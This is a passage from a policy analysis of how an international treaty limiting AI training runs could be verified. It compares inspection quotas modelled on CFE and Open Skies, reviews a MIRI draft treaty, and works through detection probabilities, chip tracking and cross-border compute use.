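The most specific proposal for who would inspect whom comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of 2025, and would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

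National governments would supply the inspectors, and a Coalition Technical Body would set standards, receive declarations and coordinate the work. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the site and approve every training run between the two thresholds. A French company training a medium-sized model in France would therefore need permission from both an American and a Chinese official. Only those two governments would have the right to receive everything the technical body learned.

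Scher and colleagues want to centralise as little as possible. They believe the United States and China would each insist on reaching its own conclusions from its own evidence. They point to the Soviet-American treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles, which left verification to the parties. They cite many other precedents, but not CFE or Open Skies, and do not use the word "quota".

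The draft nevertheless contains something close to a passive quota. A member would have to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory. The limit is the same for every country, however many data centres it has, so it is closer to the Vienna Document's flat quota of three than to CFE's percentages.

The draft has no active quotas. Any member could request a challenge inspection, but an Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, and the council would at first consist only of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, whereas a member such as Brazil would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. A veto would arouse suspicion, and the draft lets members respond to credible evidence of a violation with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. But a smaller state that suspected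 the United States or China would have no right to an inspection.

Routine checks would not need a quota, because members would accept continuous verification at their declared facilities. Inspectors could live nearby, watch through cameras, measure power use or rerun a sample of the computing work. Staffing many sites permanently would be difficult. Scher and colleagues let other members help with monitoring but do not divide the monitoring among them.

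Under this proposal, membership would grow in stages. The United States and China would begin by exchanging confidential information about their most important AI systems and data centres. Other countries could then make similar declarations in a standard format, and binding limits would follow. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while exporters would normally refuse to sell to non-members. Governments would have to negotiate for seats on the Executive Council.

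Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but might be unable to join an AI agreement because of its disputed status. It is also outside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement. CFE had no similar provision for non-members.

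### What past treaties chose

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, keeps a database of arms control agreements. Participants in a research event in April 2026 used it to look for lessons for AI. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It reports that bilateral treaties used party-on-party inspectors 95 per cent of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Institutional inspectors can come from a body that the treaty creates or from an existing organisation. The paper concludes that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate.

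Although they write of "treaties", the percentages cannot be shares of 33 treaties. A figure of 4.9 per cent would need at least 41 treaties, since one in 20 is 5.0 per cent, one in 21 is 4.8, and two make 4.9 only out of 41. The unit is probably the compliance mechanism. The figures would fit 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, or 99 mechanisms in total, though other combinations are possible. If so, a treaty with ten mechanisms counts ten times as much as a treaty with one.

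Andersson Sundén and colleagues never mention CFE, and their data seem to omit it. They report that all ten clauses forbidding interference with national technical means are in bilateral treaties, and that such a clause would be novel in a multilateral one, but CFE had one and 22 signatories. The researchers may instead have included CFE but classified the treaty or the clause differently. Scher and colleagues find similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is also multilateral.

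Adding CFE would change the percentages only slightly. If it contributed three mechanisms (the database average), all using party-on-party inspectors, the institutional share in the example above would fall from 47.4 to about 44 per cent.

The larger problem is that the percentages are weak evidence about whether party-on-party inspection can work in multilateral agreements. If every mechanism had either party-on-party or institutional inspectors, slightly more than half of the multilateral ones were party-on-party, which hardly suggests that the method is unworkable. The percentages also count every mechanism that negotiators wrote into treaties, whether or not it worked. And "multilateral" covers groups of very different sizes. The NPT has 191 members, which makes 18,145 pairs of states, compared with 435 for an agreement among thirty states. Governments may need an inspectorate for a treaty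 as large as the NPT but not for the smaller agreement.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, uses the same database to score the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score depends most on the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. It also reflects the independence of inspectors, whether inspections are automatic, the protection of national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the rules cover.

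| Agreement | Who inspects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (strategic nuclear weapons, 1991) | The two sides inspect each other | 58.69 |
| New START (strategic nuclear weapons, 2010) | The two sides inspect each other | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | The two sides inspect each other | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | The IAEA | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Members fly over one another | 36.47 |
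| Biological Weapons Convention | No agreed verification system | 18.82 |

Open Skies scores above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons, which Wan and colleagues attribute to its deep access and automatic triggers. Their wording is ambiguous, so 36.47 could be the average rather than the Open Skies score. The three highest scores belong to treaties whose parties inspect each other, even though using independent inspectors raises a treaty's score.

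Those three treaties were bilateral, and Wan and colleagues find that multilateral agreements generally have weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. Open Skies is an exception, so a large group without an inspectorate can at least agree on strong rules. But the score measures only the written rules, so it would be the same for 2018, when members made no quota flights, as for any other year.

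### The case for an inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that states cannot easily coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

Quotas in the European treaties limited the number of inspections, and a NATO committee scheduled the western ones. But the eastern states had no such committee and used their rights much less, and one dispute stopped the Open Skies quota flights for a year. An agreement among many states therefore probably needs a permanent office that can settle the timetable when members disagree. That office need not employ the inspectors, and in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a central body coordinates inspections that governments carry out.

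Credibility is likely to matter more for AI than it did for tanks. CFE inspectors and their escorts could usually agree on how many tanks were in a shed, and guests from other countries could confirm the count. A claim that a company had exceeded a training limit might depend on power readings, code samples and an estimate of how efficiently the chips had run. Most governments could not check such a claim themselves and would have to decide whose experts to believe. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which leaves more room for bias than testing for a banned chemical.

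Even a neutral inspectorate may not get to inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to call for challenge inspections when the suspected state has a powerful protector. They propose automatic triggers, so that unusual computing activity would lead to an inspection without any government making an accusation. They acknowledge that the triggers still have to be calibrated, and members would also have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual. Governments could use triggers without an inspectorate too, for example by giving members an extra inspection whenever one went off.

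The need for constant monitoring is harder to answer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want continuous monitoring of things such as electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing to be the main safeguard, with site visits as a backup. In their data, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as party-on-party inspectors did. Two states can manage constant monitoring by themselves. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But thirty governments could hardly each install cameras and sensors in every large data centre, so they would need a shared network and someone to run it.

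An inspectorate could also make better use of scarce experts. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Any inspection service would struggle to hire such engineers, but thirty national services would need many more of them than one international service. Some eastern members of CFE made no inspections, even though their officers only had to recognise military equipment. However, an international inspectorate can also lose experienced staff, as the OPCW does by generally limiting them to seven years.

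### Keeping control of inspectors and judgement

However, a government that hands inspection to an international body no longer decides when and where to look, and no longer has its own officials there to see the evidence. Under CFE, Norway could decide by itself to send a team to Russia. Under an international inspectorate, it would have to convince the agency's leadership, which would have other priorities and might be wary of offending a large member.

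Giving up these powers would not make verification fully independent of governments either. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA relied on satellite images and documents from member states when it investigated undeclared nuclear activities in Iran, and that intelligence from governments prompted its request for a special inspection in North Korea. The countries with the best intelligence would probably influence where an AI inspectorate looked, too, so a state that distrusted them would have reason to want its own inspectors.

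Sovereignty also matters to the country being inspected, and may lead it to favour an inspectorate. A foreign officer who counts tanks learns little that would help his own army build better ones. An inspector with access to an AI data centre might be able to steal a model worth billions of dollars, and under party-on-party inspection that inspector would work for a rival government. American or Chinese officials might prefer to admit the staff of one agency, bound by confidentiality rules, rather than inspectors from thirty countries. They would still have to trust the agency not to leak. Harack and colleagues say this is a perennial subject of debate about international organisations in sensitive fields, including the IAEA.

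The value of keeping control of inspections therefore depends on whether a state has the means and the right to carry them out. The United States and China have the experts and intelligence services to run their own inspections, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would guarantee them the right to do so. Most other governments would have neither the experts nor the guarantee. CFE gave smaller states an independent right to inspect, but they often could not afford to use it. Such states could have more influence through an inspectorate in which they had a vote than under national inspections run by the two leading powers.

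## A quota scheme for AI data centres, worked through

In this example, thirty states agree to limit the training of AI models and to inspect one another's data centres under CFE's long-run quota of 15 per cent. They declare 400 data centres: 220 in a group led by the United States, 120 in a group led by China, and 60 in states that belong to neither. These numbers and their division among the states in the table are invented.

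| States | Data centres in each | 15 per cent | Rounded down | With a minimum of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 150 | 22.5 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 larger US partners | 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 smaller US partners | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 100 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 partners of China | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 larger unaligned states | 14 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 smaller unaligned states | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
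| Total for all 30 | 400 | 60 | 44 | 67 |

Before rounding, the states would together have to accept 60 inspections a year, compared with 870 if every state inspected every other once. Rounding down cuts the total to 44 and leaves 23 states with no inspections. Those states have 92 data centres, almost a quarter of the total, and a company that wanted to break the limit would know to build there. CFE's minimum of one inspection per state closes this gap and raises the number of inspections to 67.

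Rounding mattered less in CFE, where the minimum applied only to the few states with very few objects of verification. In this scheme, the minimum sets the quota for most members. Small states have to open a quarter of their data centres to inspection each year, while the United States and China open about 15 per cent.

There is no technical reason to choose 15 per cent. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from seismology. A quota of 60 is low by the IAEA's standards. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at some 1,300 facilities. At that rate,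 400 data centres would receive about 920 a year.

### Dividing the inspections by CFE's method

If no state inspects a member of its own group, CFE's rules let the US-led states make 20 inspections in the China-led group, which can make 35 in return.

NATO's starting formula gave each member a share of the alliance's inspections equal to its share of the inspections the alliance accepted. Here it would give the United States 12 or 13 of its group's 20 inspections. The 50 per cent limit allows it at most 12: seven in China and one in each of China's five partners. The other thirteen members of the US-led group would share eight inspections, so five of them would have to wait a year or join another country's team. China could make at most 24 of its group's 35 inspections. Its partners would need enough trained inspectors to make the other eleven, all of which would be in the United States.

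CFE's limit of five inspections a year between members of the same group kept most of the Soviet quota open to NATO, but it would not work here. The limit would let China's five partners request 25 inspections of China between them, so they could use up its quota of 15 and shut out the US-led group. The thirteen US partners could use up the US quota in the same way. An AI agreement would need to limit the total number of inspections by a state's own group, for example to a fifth of that state's quota.

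A system of two groups does not cover the ten unaligned states. If the agreement left them out, nobody could inspect their 60 data centres, and companies from the other twenty states could rent computing there. Negotiators could make them a third group, but two groups would then compete for every quota. The agreement could divide the inspections each group must accept between the other two groups, in proportion to how many inspections those two must themselves accept.

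| Group | Inspections it must accept | Inspections it could make |
|---|---|---|
| US-led | 35 | 23 |
| China-led | 20 | 26 |
| Unaligned | 12 | 18 |

This arrangement favours the unaligned states, so the United States might object to it. The ten unaligned governments would also have to divide their 18 inspections without a committee like NATO's, and they have little in common except staying out of the other groups.

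### Dividing them by Open Skies' method

Under Open Skies rules, each unaligned state would hold its own quota without needing a group. No state could make more inspections than it had to accept, so the United States could make up to 22, China 15 and most other states one. The United States and China could each inspect the other up to eight times a year, half of China's quota rounded up.

That leaves seven inspections in China for everyone else. If the thirteen US partners and ten unaligned states each asked for one, 23 states would compete for seven inspections. Open Skies members dealt with such shortages by sharing flights. If three states shared each inspection, 21 of the 23 could take part.

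Tying the right to inspect to the duty to accept inspections would disadvantage countries with few data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the United States hosted around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 per cent. It lists Australia, Italy and South Korea among the countries with no major AI chip cluster publicly known to be in operation. If quotas depended only on large data centres, such countries might have no sites to open and therefore no right to inspect, although a dangerous model trained elsewhere could harm them too. The Open Skies negotiators avoided this problem by agreeing on a number for each state instead of calculating it. An AI agreement could give every member the right to carry out at least one inspection.

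Countries will also want to join later, as they build their own data centres. Under the Open Skies annex on *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, the members consider a new state's flights at the first regular session after it ratifies, and can ask to fly over it at the same time.

### One data centre among 400

The table shows the chance that 60 inspections will reach at least one data centre that is breaking the rules, if inspectors choose 60 different sites at random and make a fresh choice every year.

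| Data centres in violation | Chance in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 56% |
| 2 | 28% | 80% |
| 4 | 48% | 96% |
| 10 | 81% | over 99% |
| 40 | over 99% | over 99% |

If 40 sites cheat, inspectors will almost certainly visit at least one of them within the year. A single cheating site has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding inspection each year, and a 44 per cent chance (0.85⁵) of avoiding it for five years.

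Inspectors could raise the five-year figure to 75 per cent by never visiting the same site twice. But a company could then start cheating the day after a visit, knowing that nobody would return for years. Choosing sites at random keeps every site at risk of another inspection.

Even 15 per cent is optimistic, because it assumes that an inspector who arrives at any time of year will see the violation. If a forbidden training run lasts three months and leaves no trace, only the 15 or so inspections made in those months can catch it, and the chance falls below 4 per cent. Daley adds that detection after a company has trained and copied a model comes too late to serve as a warning.

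A low chance of finding any single violation was acceptable under CFE because one violation did not matter much. A regiment has room for a limited number of tanks, so a surplus large enough to threaten a neighbour had to be spread over many units or crowded into a few, where satellites would probably notice it.

A limit on training is different because a single data centre may be enough to break it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capacity of 13 large American sites at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 190,000 per site on average. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the largest training run that a state could permit would take 16 H100s about two years. Working together as efficiently, 190,000 H100s would finish it in about an hour and a half.

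Other AI limits would be closer to CFE's. If the thirty states capped the total computing each could use to run AI, a country would probably have to exceed the cap at many sites to gain much, and the bottom rows of the table would apply. The quota suits such a cap far better than it suits a ban on training one particular kind of model.

Even a small chance of being caught can deter a violation. Suppose a government gains G if its violation goes undetected and loses L if it is caught. With a 15 per cent chance of being caught, it does better to comply if 0.15L is greater than 0.85G, so L must be more than about 5.7 times G. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), warns AI researchers against designing verification around worst cases, as nuclear planners long did because they feared a surprise attack. That is good advice for most rules, but Daley notes that a large enough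 lead in AI might be lasting and decisive, and a government that believed this could risk a very large L.

### Leads, challenges and large sites

Inspectors can also use intelligence to choose sites. Suppose intelligence agencies identify 20 suspicious data centres. Inspectors could visit all 20 and use their other 40 inspections on data centres chosen at random from the remaining 380.

| Chance that the list includes the one cheating site | Chance of visiting it within a year |
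|---|---|
| 80% | 82% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 5% (no better than a random list) | 15% |
| 0% (the cheater planted false leads) | 11% |

Following leads is worth the risk, since a useless list doesn't reduce the chance of detecting a violation and a deliberately misleading one reduces it by only about four percentage points. But the United States and China would have most of the intelligence, so an unaligned state with a single inspection would have to trust their leads or pick a site blindly.

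Whistleblowers could help such states. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are simple enough to set up now, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 people knew and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64 per cent. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because a government able to intimidate one engineer into silence could probably do the same to the others.

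These inspections would find an undeclared data centre only if the members had a lead on its location and a right to go there. Under CFE's long-run rule, the United States would have to accept up to five challenge inspections a year, China three and every other state one, though any state could refuse them. There are few precedents for relying on states to make such challenges. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that international bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in its database, although they accounted for only 21 per cent of the verification mechanisms in it. An AI agreement could at least penalise refusal, for example by giving the other members two extra inspections of the refusing state's declared sites each time.

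The members could also visit every large data centre once a year. If 40 of the 400 are large, this takes 40 of the 60 inspections and leaves 20 for the 360 smaller sites. The chance of visiting a particular smaller site then falls from 15 to 6 per cent a year, which adds up to about 25 per cent over five years. Visiting every large site makes sense if only large sites can do serious harm. It also covers a lot of computing with few visits, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* attributed about 44 per cent of the world's AI capacity to just 86 sites in September 2026.

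A yearly visit would still miss most three-month training runs if they left no trace. Monthly visits to 40 sites would take 480 inspections a year, so permanent monitoring would probably be easier. CFE offers a precedent for treating such sites separately. The *Protocol on Inspection* did not count the sites where states destroyed weapons when calculating quotas, because other members could inspect those sites without a quota. If the 40 large data centres had permanent monitoring, the members could apply the 15 per cent quota to the other 360 and make 54 inspections a year.

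### Data centres compared with regiments

CFE counted every object of verification as one, whether it was a tank regiment or a repair unit. This was tolerable because armies organise themselves in units of roughly similar size. Data centres vary far more in size. The draft treaty would require states to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, while a large American site has the capacity of about 190,000 H100s. If each counted as one object, a country that concentrates its chips in a few huge buildings would have to accept very few inspections.

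Negotiators could count blocks of electrical capacity instead. Each 100 megawatts, or part of it, would be one object of verification, so a site that uses 1,000 megawatts would count as ten. With 40 sites of that size and 360 small ones, the thirty states would have 760 objects and would accept about 114 inspections a year. Each large site would average one and a half visits a year, and the small ones would keep their 15 per cent chance. Companies could no longer reduce their country's quota by merging buildings, as the Soviet army did by merging regiments.

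CFE's distinction between a site and the objects on it would also be useful, because several AI companies can rent parts of one data centre, much as several regiments can share a base. Treating each company's part as a separate object would protect the other companies' secrets during an inspection. But inspectors would have to check the cables between the parts, since chips on both sides of a wall can work on the same model.

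### Counting the chips

Errors in a list of data centres carry over into any quota calculated from it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how outside researchers find data centres by looking in satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers can draw. About 80 per cent of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. By 3 December 2026 their database covered an estimated 46 per cent of global AI capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of chips.

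The global total is also uncertain. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), it rests on financial reports and analysts' estimates because manufacturers often do not disclose exact sales.

These researchers have no right to enter a building or demand a company's records, while treaty members would have both rights. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for hidden buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and covert data centres may be hard to find. This is probably the best approach, but the tracking has to be very accurate. An error of 1 per cent would hardly have mattered under CFE, but if the members lost track of 1 per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents, the missing 150,000 would almost equal one of the large American sites.

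### What an inspector would learn

An inspector who visits the right data centre may still not recognise a violation, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. If a visit reveals a violation only half the time, the chance of catching a single cheating site falls to 7.5 per cent a year and about 32 per cent over five years.

Scher and Thiergart expect that if a government is trying to hide what its chips are doing, it will be difficult to tell from outward signs such as power use. Harack and colleagues are hopeful about the next few years but judge that rules about computations in data centres cannot be verified today. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, expects that a treaty to pause training now would probably require shutting data centres down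 and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off.

Until better tools exist, negotiators could choose rules that an inspector can check by looking. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could then examine cables and network equipment instead of computations. Scher and Thiergart think this approach would require only minor changes to existing technology.

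Such a rule would leave some risks uncovered. Daley observes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer, without a new training run. A data centre with slow outside links could still run models this way.

### Runs that cross borders

A company can use chips on another continent without moving them, whereas an army has to move a tank to where it wants to use it. Epoch AI notes that the arrangements under which AI companies rent a particular data centre are often secret. An inspector in Brazil might therefore find a building full of properly declared chips and not know that a company in a third country was using them to train a model.

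A developer could also spread one training run over several countries. If it uses ten of the 400 data centres, the 60 random inspections have an 81 per cent chance of reaching at least one. But inspecting one site may not reveal the violation, because each site's share of the computing is below the limit. The chance of reaching at least two of the ten is 46 per cent, and even then the inspectors may come from different governments. CFE's members did not have to share their conclusions, so under the same arrangement two teams could each inspect part of the run without recognising it. An AI agreement would need a rule closer to that of Open Skies, which lets every member obtain the images from every flight.

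The agreement could also require data centres to keep a register of their customers and the hours each used the chips. Inspectors would compare registers from different countries and add up the hours for each customer. A developer might use shell companies to hide its total, but it would have to do so at every site, and the physical connections between the sites might still reveal it.

### Data centres on foreign soil

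CFE counted inspections of troops stationed abroad against the quota of the country the troops belonged to, and capped the total number of inspections on the host's territory. These rules are a useful starting point for data centres that companies from one country own in another.

Suppose American companies own six of the 14 data centres in one of the unaligned states. Under CFE's rules, those six would count towards the American total, raising it from 150 to 156 and the American quota from 22 to 23. The host's own quota would be 15 per cent of its remaining eight, or one inspection. The limit on inspections in its territory would be 15 per cent of all 14, or two.

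The next CFE rule would not work with so few inspections. It did not allow the share of inspections used on a foreign army's units to exceed that army's share of the objects in the country. The American companies own six of the data centres there, or 43 per cent, but one of the two inspections allowed each year is 50 per cent. Nobody could inspect any of the six, so they would be a good place for forbidden work. Negotiators could solve this by rounding up or by applying the rule over several years. Three years would allow six inspections, of which two could be at American sites.

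Ownership is a harder problem, because a brigade belongs to one army, while a data centre in Abu Dhabi might have an Emirati owner, an American operator and a French customer. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that the risks depend partly on whether an American or a foreign company operates the site, and that the host country may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates.

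Making the host responsible for admitting inspectors therefore seems best, because its police and courts can enforce access. Open Skies worked this way, with each state accepting flights over its whole territory, regardless of who owned the property below. The drawback is that companies could shift inspections to other countries by moving their chips there. If American companies moved 50 of their 150 data centres abroad, the American quota would fall from 22 to 15, and the new hosts would have to accept most of the difference.

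Even if the host has the duty, the operator's government will want to be present. Under CFE, inspectors could enter buildings that the United States used in another country only if an American was on the escort team. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes this as both a right and an obligation to supply an escort. An AI agreement should include the obligation too, or a government could block an inspection by sending no escort.

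### Trade secrets

Companies and the states that depend on them would resist inspections by thirty governments. Daley says a monitor checking one training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. He expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents use those doubts to demand still more access.

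CFE negotiators faced a smaller version of this problem. If escorts said an armoured vehicle only looked like a troop carrier, inspectors could have its doors opened and look in from outside, while the escorts covered any sensitive equipment (*Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, a British statute, reproduces the rule). This worked because the inspectors only needed to see whether a squad of infantry would fit. Data centre inspectors could likewise count chips or check cables with the screens covered. They could not check a computation this way, because the data that would prove compliance may itself be the secret.

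Daley proposes designing monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a state is complying, and letting the inspected state check what the equipment has recorded. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he does not think this proves that the method would work against a government's intelligence service. Until that is proven, a quota gives companies some protection. Under the example's rules, an American company with ten data centres could expect one or two visits a year, which would expose it far less than permanent monitoring. Shared teams would weaken this protection because each visit would bring inspectors from more governments into the building.

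Governments may also worry that a list of data centres would help attackers choose targets. Brookings reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East in March 2026. A treaty would add little to this danger for the largest sites, which anyone can already find in commercial satellite images, but it would add more for small ones.

### The pace of change

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it would grow by a factor of about 2.3 in one year and 64 in five. The 56 per cent chance of catching a single cheating site within five years offers little reassurance, because the site could be obsolete by the time an inspector arrived.

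Data centres still take long enough to build for a yearly list to keep up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 in Germany, though the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took only 13. If states had to declare a data centre when construction began, other members would normally have at least a year to plan for it. A percentage quota like CFE's would also adjust automatically to the number of sites. If declared sites doubled to 800, the number of inspections before rounding would rise to 120, while fixed quotas like those of Open Skies would stay at 60 until the members renegotiated them.

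The limit would become outdated sooner than the quota. Better algorithms can let a company train a more capable model with the same amount of computing, so a training run within the limit may be harmless this year but dangerous two years later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI, whose capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, with chemical weapons, for which inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work. The thirty states could review the limit every year, as Open Skies members reviewed their flights. They would have to decide in advance what happens if they disagree, because keeping last year's limit would favour whichever state had gained most from better algorithms.
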